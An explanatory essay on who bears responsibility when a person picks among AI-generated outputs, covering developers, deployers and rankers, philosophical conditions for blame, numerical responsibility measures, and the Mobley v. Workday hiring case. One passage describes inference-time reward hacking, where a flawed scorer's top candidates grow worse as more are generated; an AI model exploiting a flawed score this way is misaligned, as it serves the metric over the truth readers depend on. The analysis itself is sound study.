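# Who is responsible when a person chooses among AI-generated options

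## The pipeline, its participants and the kinds of responsibility

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer a single request with several outputs and leave the final choice to a person. A writing tool offers a few drafts, an image generator shows a grid of pictures, and recruitment software gives a manager a ranked list of applicants. A person who picks an output that later harms someone did not make it, often saw only a fraction of the alternatives, and was using software that one company built and another installed. They are still the most obvious person to blame, because the output would not have been used if they had not picked it. Moral philosophy and law both bear on how much responsibility falls on the person choosing and how much stays with the two companies. The same question arises over credit when the chosen output turns out well.

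### From request to release

Suppose a news site uses an AI system to write short items. An editor asks for one about a fraud investigation. The system writes 64 versions, a second program scores them and keeps 8, and the editor reads those 8 and publishes one. That version falsely accuses a named person of fraud.

The editor typed the request, but the news site will usually have added standing instructions about length, house style and which documents the system may use. An organisation that puts an AI system to use in this way is the deployer. If the deployer never connected the system to the court records, the editor cannot make up for that by rewording the request.

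The request goes to a generator, in this case a language model, which is a program that composes text a fragment at a time. It selects each fragment partly by chance, so one request can yield 64 different briefs. Each brief is a candidate, and the 64 together are the pool. The developer, the company that built the system, controls the model's training and has the most influence over how often its output contains fabricated claims. The deployer decides how many candidates to request. No person decides what any particular sentence says, including the one that makes the accusation.

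A ranker, which is software that scores, orders or removes candidates before a person sees them, then cuts the pool to a shortlist of 8. Whoever chose its scoring rule controls this step. That may be the developer, if the ranker came with the product, or the deployer, if the news site tuned it to the stories its readers click on. A rule that rewards clicks could easily rank a brief with a name and a crime in it above a more cautious one. Some systems show no shortlist. In best-of-n, the system generates n candidates and keeps the one that scores highest or pleases most. If software does the scoring, the person may see a single text with no hint that there were others.

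The editor is the selector, the person who picks, approves or rejects candidates. She can take any of the 8, rewrite one, send the request back or publish nothing, but she cannot choose any of the 56 that the ranker removed. The deployer also sets her working conditions: how many briefs she must get through in an hour, whether she has the source documents open beside the drafts, and whether anybody reads the text after her. She also formally releases the text, though the deployer owns the site and can add a second reader beforehand and publish a correction afterwards. The last participants are the people affected, here the person accused and the readers who believe the accusation, who control no part of the pipeline.

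One party can hold several of these positions. A freelance writer with a chatbot subscription is both deployer and user, and a publisher that trains its own model is both developer and deployer. Even where the positions are separate, it may be unclear how to attribute responsibility among developers, deployers and users once outcomes depend on what a generative AI system contributes, as Klenk (2025) points out in *The Ethics of Generative AI*. Klenk adds that fluent output encourages people to treat the system as a collaborator whose judgement they can defer to, even when they know it understands nothing.

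### What the machine leaves to the person

Picking one brief out of eight is only one way to involve a person in such a process. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a scale of ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people operate undersea vehicles from a distance. As Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated them in 2000, the levels run from a computer that gives no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. The levels in between distinguish four arrangements that matter for a selector.

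| Arrangement | Level | At the news desk | What remains for the editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine offers all the options | 2 | She sees all 64 briefs | The whole choice, if she has time to read them |
| The machine narrows the options | 3 | She sees 8 | A choice among the 8, or a refusal |
| The machine suggests one | 4, or 5 if it also carries out the suggestion once she approves | She sees 1 | Yes or no |
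| The machine acts unless stopped | 6 | The brief goes live in ten minutes unless she blocks it | A veto |

With each row down the table, the scoring rule determines more of the effective decision. In the last row, the accusation appears even if the editor does nothing, so any contribution she makes to the harm is an omission. The top row may not give her the most control, even though it appears to, because 64 briefs are a lot to read carefully on a deadline. If she skims, she may have more control over one text than over all of them.

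The level of automation can also differ between parts of the same process. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, follow Parasuraman and colleagues in splitting the work of a human and a machine into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. At the news desk, the software does nearly all the gathering and analysis, the software and the editor share the decision, and the editor publishes by hand. Publishing is the most visible step and the one most under human control, but it depends on gathering and analysis that the editor may have no independent way to check.

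### Four meanings of "responsible"

People who disagree about who is responsible for the false accusation may be using "responsible" in different senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a drunken sea captain, retold in *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew, which was his job, and he was responsible for the loss of the ship, which he caused by getting drunk every night. Hart separated four senses of the word: role, cause, liability, and the mental capacity to answer for one's acts. A working editor's capacity is seldom in doubt. Douer and Meyer distinguish role, causal, legal and moral responsibility, a slightly different list that suits automated systems better.

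Role responsibility consists of the duties that go with a position, which exist before anything goes wrong. The editor has a duty to check what she publishes, and the deployer has a duty to give her the means to do so.

A party is causally responsible for an outcome to the extent that its act or omission made a difference to that outcome, whether or not the party deserves blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. That person caused the explosion but may not be to blame for it. A person is morally responsible for an act if they stand in the right relation to it for others to praise or blame them for it.

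Legal responsibility concerns whether a court may convict someone or order them to pay. It can fall on a party that few people would call immoral. For example, an employer may have to pay for harm that an employee did at work, and the employer may be a company, which has no mind that could be guilty.

These kinds of responsibility can diverge widely, which matters for a selector. Douer and Meyer describe a mismatch between an operator's role and the operator's actual influence on results, and they trace it to several causes. The operator may lack the authority to act, like an editor who has no right to hold a story back. The system may be too opaque for the operator to steer, even with full authority. Or chance may largely determine the result, so that an editor who is free to reject anything may still hardly change the odds of a bad one. In all these cases, they warn, other people may hold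 the human fully liable in law for a harm to which she contributed very little. They conclude that putting a human into the loop does not by itself give that human a meaningful part in what happens. That seems right, but it settles only the causal question, because a person can still be blameworthy for a small contribution.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually name two conditions for moral responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The person must have had enough control over the act and must have known well enough what she was doing. Each condition is necessary, and on the usual view the two together are enough.

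The editor seems to have a weak case for saying she lacked control. One common test is whether a person could have done otherwise, and she could have chosen any of the seven alternatives on the shortlist or deleted the name. But she controlled only whether this text went out, not how the accusation got into it or why the ranker let it through.

Whether the editor meets the knowledge condition is harder to settle. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. Mary falls and breaks an arm. For John to be to blame, it seems that he must have been aware of what he was doing, of its moral significance, of its likely consequences, and (some philosophers add) of an alternative. If he thought the button was a light switch, he doesn't meet the first of these conditions. The editor knows that she is publishing an accusation,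 that an accusation of fraud is serious, and that she could publish something else, but she doesn't know that the accusation is false.

Ignorance excuses a person only if it is not their own fault. The philosopher Holly Smith coined the term "benighting act" for an earlier act or omission that leaves someone ignorant later, such as throwing away the booklet that explains the button. An editor who never opened the court file may have done the same, and her blame for publishing would then derive from her blame for not looking. Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy draw an uncomfortable conclusion from this line of thought. If blame always requires awareness, she is to blame for not looking only if she realised at the time that she ought to look, and many careless people would escape blame. Their critics reply that a belief can count as awareness even when the person isn't thinking about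 it. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy still seems to be at fault. An editor who knows that AI systems invent facts, but isn't thinking about it at the end of a long shift, is in much the same position.

Philosophers also disagree about how specific the foresight has to be. Some hold that a person must have believed that this exact kind of harm could follow. Others think it is enough to have believed that someone might be harmed in some way. On the stricter view, perhaps nobody in the example qualifies, because nobody considered that the system might produce an accusation of fraud against an innocent person. On the looser view, the editor qualifies, and so do the developer and the deployer, who may know much better than she does how often the system makes mistakes.

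### Blame and credit

Suppose instead that the brief was accurate and well written. It would be odd to praise the editor highly for picking it, partly because publishing true stories is an editor's basic job, with or without AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral responsibility observes that a minor wrong may reasonably earn blame, while minimally decent behaviour does not seem to be enough for praise.

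AI help may widen the difference between blame and praise. According to Klenk, Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued in 2023 that a person who writes with such help is open to blame if the text goes wrong but does not deserve matching praise if it goes well. If they are right, whenever a task changes from writing to selecting, the worker risks about as much blame but can earn less praise. The argument is strongest for someone who takes the first acceptable draft. A person who rejects sixty drafts for good reasons has exercised some skill and seems to deserve some credit.

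### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts from how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. This division rests on a transfer of control from maker to operator. Once the maker has specified what the device will do, the operator can predict its behavior and takes over responsibility for using it.

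Machines that learn upset the usual division of responsibility between maker and operator, because no manual can list what they will do. Matthias imagines an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable cost. The maker could not have predicted this, and no operator decided on it. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible, and he calls these cases the responsibility gap. Societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of some losses that are no one's fault, but he worries that such losses will multiply.

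Unlike the elevator, the generator at the news desk is a language model, which does not usually keep learning while people use it. But Matthias also argued that the makers of neural networks, which include language models, cannot read what is stored in them and can only test them and watch what they do. This is still true enough to apply to the editor's case, where the developer did not put the accusation into the model and could not have found it by inspecting the model.

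Unlike the elevator, the news desk has an editor. Matthias considers human review as a remedy only in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer. The trivial solution, he says, is to have a human expert verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility, but he dismisses it because the software was meant for places with no expert available. He adds that if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. But firms use generative AI precisely where someone can review the results, because reviewing is much quicker than writing. Whether that person closes the responsibility gap depends on whether she can actually verify the results, and Matthias says that supervision fails where the machine has an informational advantage over the supervisor. Some philosophers deny that the gap exists.

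The opposite worry is that a person will be blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the technology's reputation instead. Elish allows that this can happen by accident or by intention.

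Her main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, so they had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full throughout, so they decided that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish says that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that the headline left out the designers of the control room, the managers who kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and the regulators who ignored the problems.

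Matthias fears that nobody will answer for the harm, while Elish fears that the wrong person will. Both can be right about the same event, since people are tempted to blame whoever was most closely involved when a harm has no clear author. A headline stating that an editor had approved a false accusation would be true, as were large parts of the coverage in 1979. But it would leave out whoever chose a scoring rule that favoured names and crimes, and whoever decided how many briefs an editor should clear in an hour.

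## Measuring how much a choice contributes to the result

Computer scientists and engineers have proposed several numerical measures of causal responsibility. For the editor who published the false accusation, one measure could give a share of less than a tenth, while another would give the highest possible score. The results differ because the measures compare what happened with different alternatives.

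### Counting a choice in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. Each such answer halves the list of candidates, so three answers can single out one brief from a shortlist of 8. The editor's pick therefore supplies at most 3 bits. In general, picking 1 of n candidates supplies at most log₂(n) bits. The ranker had already cut 64 briefs to 8. This was also a reduction by a factor of eight, so it supplied up to 3 bits too, or half of the selection by this count.

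Most real choices supply less than the maximum information because they are partly predictable. Suppose the editor takes the top-ranked brief nine times out of ten and otherwise picks one of the remaining seven with equal probability. Anyone who knows the ranking can usually guess what she will publish, so her choice carries only about 0.75 bits on average.

In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* (2025), the essayist Gwern counts the bits that went into an illustration made with the image generator Midjourney. Five to ten rounds of picking the best of four images supplied less than 20 bits, and the text prompt, about 40 characters long, supplied less than 20 more. Most of the rest came from a borrowed style reference and from some 9,000 earlier ratings that had taught the generator Gwern's taste. The total was under 65 bits, compared with fewer than 10 for a blogger who types a couple of words and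 takes the first result. Gwern guesses that the illustration took about 100 times the effort for about 6 times the information, so the count is a poor measure of effort. By this count, though, a person who sends a request back many times can contribute far more than one who picks once.

Even so, selection accounts for a small part of the information in a finished text. Gwern estimates that the English in image prompts carries under half a bit per character. At half a bit, a 600-character brief would hold 300 bits, and the ranker and the editor together selected at most 6 of them. But bits don't measure what is at stake. Adding "publish nothing" as a ninth option raises the editor's maximum only from 3 bits to about 3.17, although only that option was certain to spare the person accused.

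### How far best-of-n shifts the output

Keeping the highest-scoring of n independent candidates, as best-of-n does, has the same effect as drawing once from a different model that tends to score better. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work out what that different model looks like. Let F(y) be the chance that a fresh output scores no higher than some output y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. All n draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that they all score strictly lower leaves the probability that the system returns y itself, provided that no two different outputs share a score:

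P(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

If the scores vary continuously, so that ties never happen, the formula is simpler. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that best-of-n then multiplies the original probability of an output y by n·F(y)ⁿ⁻¹, where F(y) is the probability that a randomly generated output scores no higher than y. With n = 8, the highest-scoring output becomes 8 times as likely, and an output with the median score becomes one-sixteenth as likely.

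The usual summary of such a shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the outputs that the new model produces, of the logarithm of how much likelier each has become. For best-of-n the standard expression is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. The log n would be the whole answer if every winner had become n times as likely. The subtracted term is there because most winners fall somewhat short of the top of the scale. For n = 8 the result is 1.20, or 1.74 bits after conversion, and for n = 64 it is 4.58 bits. If the editor's taste has nothing to do with the ranker's score, picking her favourite of 8 is best-of-8 done by hand. She moves the published text by about 1.74 bits, although it takes 3 bits to state which of the eight she picked.

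The expression is exact for continuous scores. Many papers treated it as always exact, but Beirami and colleagues showed that in general it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model produces 0 or 1 with equal probability and a scorer rates 1 higher. Taking more draws can at most make 1 certain, which is a shift of 1 bit, but the expression grows without limit. With n draws, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely single output. The expression is nearly exact for news briefs several sentences long, because a model rarely produces the same brief word for word. It can be far too high for a system that answers only "approve" or "reject".

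The same paper shows that the winner of n draws beats a single fresh draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time. This limit is 89% for 8 draws and 98% for 64, so the last 56 briefs raise it by less than ten percentage points. Winning is judged by the scorer's own standard, which may have little to do with whether a brief is true.

### What selection does to the risk of a false claim

Selection can remove almost all of the risk of publishing a false claim or none of it, depending on what the person selects for. Suppose an editor chooses from a shortlist of 8 briefs, each with an independent 10% chance of containing a false claim. The chance that at least one of them contains a false claim is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. If she picks on style alone, and style is unrelated to accuracy, she publishes a false claim 10% of the time, the same as if she had published the first draft unread. If she can recognise every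 false claim, she has no accurate brief to choose only when all 8 contain one, which happens once in a hundred million shortlists.

False claims may also be more common in one style of writing than in another. Suppose a fifth of the briefs are vivid, with a name and a crime in the first line, and the rest are plain. If 30% of the vivid briefs and 5% of the plain ones contain a false claim, the overall rate is still 10%. An editor who never checks a fact can still change the risk of choosing a false brief by preferring one style.

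| Briefs to pick from | False claims published if she prefers vivid briefs | False claims published if she prefers plain briefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 14% | 6% |
| 8 | 26% | 5% |
| 64 | 30% | 5% |

Each additional candidate makes the editor who likes vivid writing more likely to publish a false claim. The ranker can also remove the safer option for her colleague, who prefers plain writing. If it ranks vivid briefs higher when it cuts 64 briefs to 8, no plain ones remain about 96% of the time, and in those cases each editor publishes a false claim 30% of the time. The editors see as many briefs as before, but the colleague's preference for plain writing no longer lowers the risk.

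In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare the general problem to the winner's curse in auctions. The highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth, and the top scorer among many candidates is likely to have a score that overstates its quality. They prove that, under fairly broad conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as the number of candidates, n, grows or changes direction exactly once. In the pattern that worries them, quality rises at first because the score weeds out bad candidates, then falls as the flaws in the score outweigh that benefit. The vivid briefs are a worse case, since accuracy declines from the second candidate onwards.

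The method for finding the turning point needs a sample of outputs with both the ranker's scores and a measure of true quality. A deployer could collect one by fact-checking a few hundred briefs, and then change n or the scoring rule. An editor who sees one shortlist at a time can't collect that sample or make those changes. This is a good reason to count the choice of n as part of the deployer's causal contribution.

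### How much the machine has already settled

The person's share also depends on how far her action merely repeats what the machine recommended. Douer and Meyer measure this with the ratio

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the action finally taken, such as releasing or rejecting a brief. Y consists of the information the machine acquired, its analysis and the action it selected. H(Z) is the entropy of Z, the average uncertainty about the action for someone who knows only how often each action occurs. It equals the sum of −p log₂(p) over all possible actions, where p is the probability of each action. H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who also knows Y. The ratio is 0 if Y completely determines the action, and 1 if knowing Y does not help predict it.

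If software recommends releasing half of all briefs and rejecting the rest, and an editor follows either recommendation 95% of the time, she also releases half, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The uncertainty that remains given the recommendation is −0.95·log₂(0.95) − 0.05·log₂(0.05), or about 0.29 bits, so her share is about 0.29. If she follows the software 99% of the time, her share is about 0.08. This is larger than the 1% of cases in which she disagrees because rare departures are surprising, and surprising outcomes count heavily in entropy.

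Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simplified weapon system that classifies objects as targets or harmless "noise" and leaves the decision to engage to an operator. They describe the ability of both human and machine by detection sensitivity (d′), the distance between the average target signal and the average noise signal in standard deviations. A rational operator's share is below 20% when the machine's sensitivity is more than double the operator's, and close to zero when it is more than triple. If the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40–60% when both are good and 60–80% when both are poor, because the operator has little reason to defer to a poor machine.

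The operator's share rises again if she and the machine's designers want different things. Even with a machine three times as sensitive as she is, her share rises from under 10% to 40–50% when their thresholds for action are very different. An editor who cares much more about avoiding false accusations than the ranker's designers did would, on this model, have reason to overrule the ranker even if it spots errors better than she does. Less intuitively, the operator's share is the same whether she must approve each action or can only stop it, because the same information passes between her and the machine in both arrangements. However, the model leaves out time, and a veto that expires in ten minutes is less useful than one that doesn't expire.

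These figures are based on the assumptions that the operator is rational, knows how good the machine is, and observes something the machine does not. The last assumption is often false for generated text. An editor without the source documents reads the same words the ranker scored, so the model probably overestimates what she can add.

The ratio also gives odd results at the extremes. An editor who always does the opposite of what the software recommends gets a share of 0, because the recommendation predicts her choice perfectly, while one who ignores it and tosses a coin gets 1. A more serious problem is that an editor who checks every brief against the court file and finds that the software was right 99% of the time gets the same 0.08 as one who approves nearly everything unread. The ratio measures what a person adds to the software's output over many decisions, so it is useful for deciding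 whether a review step is worth having, but not for judging whether a particular reviewer did her job.

### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

The model describes an ideal operator, and real people may behave differently. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested it on 60 students at Tel Aviv University. The students played factory inspectors who judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green square showed an automatic classifier's result. The lengths were easy to tell apart for half of the students (d′ = 2.3) and hard for the others (d′ = 1). Each student did 100 trials with a good classifier, which was right 87% of the time, and 100 with a poor one, which was right 69% of the time. The students then rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

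| Student | Classifier | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The measured share was close to the calculated one except when poor judges worked with a good classifier. These judges should have left almost everything to the classifier, but they intervened so often that their combined sensitivity was 2.0, below the 2.3 they would have reached by always following it. A high measured share can therefore reflect overconfidence, and a deployer that encourages reviewers to disagree more would raise the share without necessarily reducing mistakes.

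The students' sense of their own responsibility followed the measured pattern fairly well. It depended most on how good they thought the classifier was, and less on how much they had actually contributed. If that holds outside the laboratory, reviewers will feel less responsible for the output of a system with a good reputation, whether or not it deserves one. But the experiment was very different from editing, since the students judged a single length and learned after every trial whether they had been right.

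Other people may see the person's share quite differently. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines a cheese factory in Israel where sensors report that a milk tank is empty and an operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor in one of the 30 tanks reports a full tank as empty, but alerts are still correct 99.975% of the time. Even when the operator remembers the tank as full, there is a 99.8% chance that the alert is correct. Flushing a full tank costs about 5,000 shekels on average and a needless inspection costs 750, so the cheapest policy is always to believe the alert. Under that policy, the machine determines what the operator does, so the operator's calculated share is zero.

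The researchers told five employees about an operator who had obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. A control-room operator thought the person in the story bore little responsibility, while the shift supervisor, the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker held that person fully responsible. The researchers call these answers anecdotal, and five people in one dairy can't establish a general tendency. But the four had some reason to blame the operator, who could have called the supervisor who had filled the tank half an hour earlier. The calculation allowed only for flushing the tank or climbing up to look inside. A phone call might have been worth making, so the calculated value of zero depends partly on which options the researchers included.

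An average over many alerts is a poor basis for judging one of them. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, acknowledge that the entropy ratio cannot be calculated for a single past event, and they offer two other measures. The first compares the beliefs a rational person would form from all the available information with those she would form from the machine's information alone and from her own alone. Her share is 0 if her own information changes nothing, 1 if the machine's changes nothing, and 0.5 if both point to the same beliefs. The second compares the expected value of what the person actually did with that of the best available action. It is 1 for the best action and approaches 0 for much worse ones, though how quickly it falls depends on the units used for the values.

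The two measures together come closer to the ordinary idea of fault in the editor's case. If she had only the brief and the ranker's score, her information share is near 0, and publishing may have been reasonable. If the court file was open beside the draft and named somebody else, her information share is near 1, and publishing was plainly unreasonable. The entropy ratio could be 0.08 in both cases.

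### Whether the outcome turned on one person

A different approach looks at a single event and asks how close a person's act came to being decisive. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern start from two elections. Each person who votes for the winner is less responsible for a win of 11–0 than for a win of 6–5. Their degree of responsibility is

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the person's act became decisive. In the 6–5 vote every winning vote is already decisive, so N is 0 and each of those voters scores 1. In the 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch first, which gives each voter 1/6. Anyone whose act was not a cause of the outcome at all scores 0.

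Suppose the news site requires two reviewers to approve a brief, and both approve the false one. Either of them could have stopped it, so each scores 1. Now suppose that either reviewer can release a brief alone, and both do. Neither was decisive, because the other would have released it anyway. Each would have been decisive if the other had refused, which is one change, so each scores 1/2. With ten reviewers, each scores 1 if all ten must approve, and 1/10 if any of them can release the brief alone and all ten do. On this measure, a firm dilutes responsibility when it adds people who can each release the brief alone, but not when it adds compulsory approvals.

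The scores in the first arrangement add up to 2, so they are not shares of a fixed total. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that degree of responsibility doesn't behave like a probability, even though it lies between 0 and 1. A court dividing compensation among several parties could not take the percentages directly from these scores. At the news desk, the editor scores 1 because the accusation would not have appeared if she had picked something else. Whoever made the ranker prefer vivid briefs also scores 1 if a neutral rule would have removed this brief.

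Douer and Meyer object that the measure is deterministic, covers only a known set of past actions, and is better suited to people who can substitute for one another than to a person and a machine doing interdependent work. The objection is fair if the measure is used to design a review process, but weaker if it is used after the event to judge whether a particular approval mattered, because the facts are then known.

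Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which allows for uncertainty about the facts. It is the average degree of responsibility across the situations the person considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler 2016) illustrates it with a firing squad of ten in which only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. An editor who publishes a brief without checking it, correctly believing that a tenth of such briefs contain false claims, also has a degree of blame of 1/10. If she wrongly believes that the system never makes mistakes, her degree of blame is 0, which seems too generous if the developer's warning was on her screen.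 Anyone applying the definition has to decide whether to use the beliefs she had or those she should have had.

### A small share and full blame

An editor who follows the software 99% of the time can have a share of 0.08 in decisions generally and a degree of responsibility of 1 for the false accusation, because the share describes a long run of decisions and the degree of responsibility describes a single one. Blame usually concerns a particular act. The 92% that the machine accounts for does not reduce her blame either, just as adding a second compulsory reviewer does not reduce the first reviewer's. She can be fully to blame for releasing the brief if she had good reason to doubt it and could have rejected the whole shortlist, however predictable her approval was.

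How much a choice contributes to the result depends on what it is compared with. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) defines an action's blameworthiness relative to an alternative action, taking into account what each party could know. If style and accuracy are unrelated, publishing this unchecked brief instead of another from the shortlist did not raise the risk of a false claim, which was 10% either way. Compared with publishing nothing, it raised the risk from zero to 10%. Arguments that the editor made no difference usually rely on the first comparison, while arguments that she is fully to blame rely on the second.

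In the editor's defense, a veto means little without independent information. If she can't tell true briefs from false ones, she can use her veto only to change how much the site publishes. Rejecting half of the briefs at random would halve the number of both false accusations and accurate stories, and 10% of what remained would still be false. To be sure of avoiding the harm, she would have to reject every brief, and most employers would dismiss her for that.

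This reply is strong if the deployer never gave her access to the court records, or allowed her only thirty seconds for each brief. It is weak if she could easily have opened the records and had time to read them, because she could then have used her veto knowing what they contained.

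## Filters that act before the person chooses, and when the law treats them as the decision

A person can veto only the options that the software lets through. In hiring, unlike in ranking news briefs, those options are people, and being filtered out may itself harm them. The manager who makes the final choice may never learn that they applied. Courts and legislatures have therefore had to determine whether the software's filtering is itself a decision or only preparation for one that a person makes later.

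### Where a hiring pipeline loses people

In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) studied a municipality that was considering an AI recruitment tool. They interviewed staff, mapped the existing hiring process and the tool as networks of steps, and worked out what would happen if the municipality added the tool to the process. The tool was not yet in use there, so their results describe the design of the process.

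Without the tool, applicants for a senior post send in a CV. A recruiter and the hiring manager score it separately on a four-point scale, then meet to agree a shortlist. Shortlisted applicants take a personality test and an interview, the recruiter checks their references, and the manager picks one. This process isn't especially transparent either, because nobody records the reasons for the shortlist.

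The tool first removes applicants who fail a hard requirement, then interviews the rest by chat. It doesn't read CVs. Fixed rules and language models score the answers, and the software ranks the applicants by their total scores. The developer and the employer together write a template that sets the questions, scoring methods and weights. Evaluators on the developer's side score a minority of applicants by hand, but the list the employer receives doesn't show which ones.

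Brännström and colleagues compare three ways of fitting the tool into the process.

| Integration | What the tool replaces | What staff still do before the interviews | Who drops out on the ranking alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Intake and the check of hard requirements | Score every remaining applicant, then meet | Nobody |
| Assessment | The separate human scoring as well | Meet, with the ranking in front of them | Nobody formally, though the ranking shapes the meeting |
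| Full | The shortlist meeting as well | Nothing | Everyone below the cut-off |

Under full integration, no one at the municipality sees the applicants below the cut-off. Staff still exercise real judgement later, but only over the applicants above it. The middle version keeps a human meeting, but people no longer arrive with opinions from having scored the CVs. Accepting the ranking takes no effort, while overriding it means opening the detailed scores for each applicant. The researchers expect this to favour automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it.

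The claim that the AI alone excludes people under full integration needs two qualifications. In all three versions, the software removes applicants who fail the hard requirements without anyone looking at them, but it is only applying conditions that people chose, such as holding a nursing licence. Also, a human evaluator scored some of the applicants below the cut-off. The researchers' phrase "AI judgment alone" is slightly too strong for those applicants, though neither they nor the recruiter could tell that from the list.

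The tool is identical in all three versions, so a test of its accuracy or bias would give the same result each time. The versions differ in how many people the tool can exclude before the hiring manager sees them, and the deployer settles that when it chooses the integration. The researchers list "Can I take responsibility for this decision, given how it was reached?" among the questions a hiring manager has good reason to ask. Under full integration, she could answer yes for the people she interviewed and turned down, but hardly for the ones she never heard of.

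### Mobley v. Workday

In the leading American case about such a filter, Derek Mobley sued the software's developer, Workday, rather than the employers that used it. Workday sells software through which employers receive and process job applications. Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, said that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools, and that he was rejected every time although he was qualified (HR Dive, 2024). One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. His suit, filed in 2023, alleged discrimination by race, age and disability.

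The federal discrimination laws bind employers, employment agencies, unions and their agents, and Workday was not offering him a job. In January 2024 the federal court in Northern California dismissed his complaint because he had not alleged enough to show that Workday was an employment agency. According to the law firm Proskauer, he added two theories the next month, that Workday was an "indirect employer" or that it was the employers' agent.

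The law blog Workforce Bulletin quotes a hypothetical that the court sent both sides before a hearing that May. Suppose a developer knowingly sells employers a service that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Would anyone be liable? An employer that didn't know about the screen could argue that it didn't intend to discriminate, and the developer could argue that it wasn't the one hiring.

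In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin accepted the agent theory in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday their "traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to the interview stage". An outside recruiter given this function becomes the employer's agent, and she saw no reason to treat software differently. She distinguished a tool that mechanically applies an employer's own criteria from one that takes part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. In the municipality's pipeline, the check of hard requirements looks like the first kind of tool and the ranking like the second.

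The judge rejected the employment agency theory and left the indirect employer theory undecided, as the law firm Seyfarth notes. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the plaintiff proceed with the claim of disparate impact, which is that a seemingly neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group, regardless of intent. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling established that a developer can be liable but did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

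In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* allowed other applicants to join the age claim against Workday. Workday objected that its tools affect applicants differently from one employer to the next. According to Proskauer's summary, the court found that using the recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen people was a single policy, and that applicants shared the injury of being "denied the right to compete on equal footing with other candidates". On that view, the system injures an applicant when it marks her down unfairly, whether or not a careful manager would have hired her. The group could be enormous, since Workday's own figure for rejected applications was about 1.1 billion, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights.

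In January 2026 Workday argued more broadly that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants against disparate impact. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have agreed, while an earlier decision in Mobley's own district reached the opposite conclusion. In March the judge ruled on a motion to dismiss parts of the case. The lawyer Heather Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, sums up the ruling's effect as "not much, carry on". Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June the judge also let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there.

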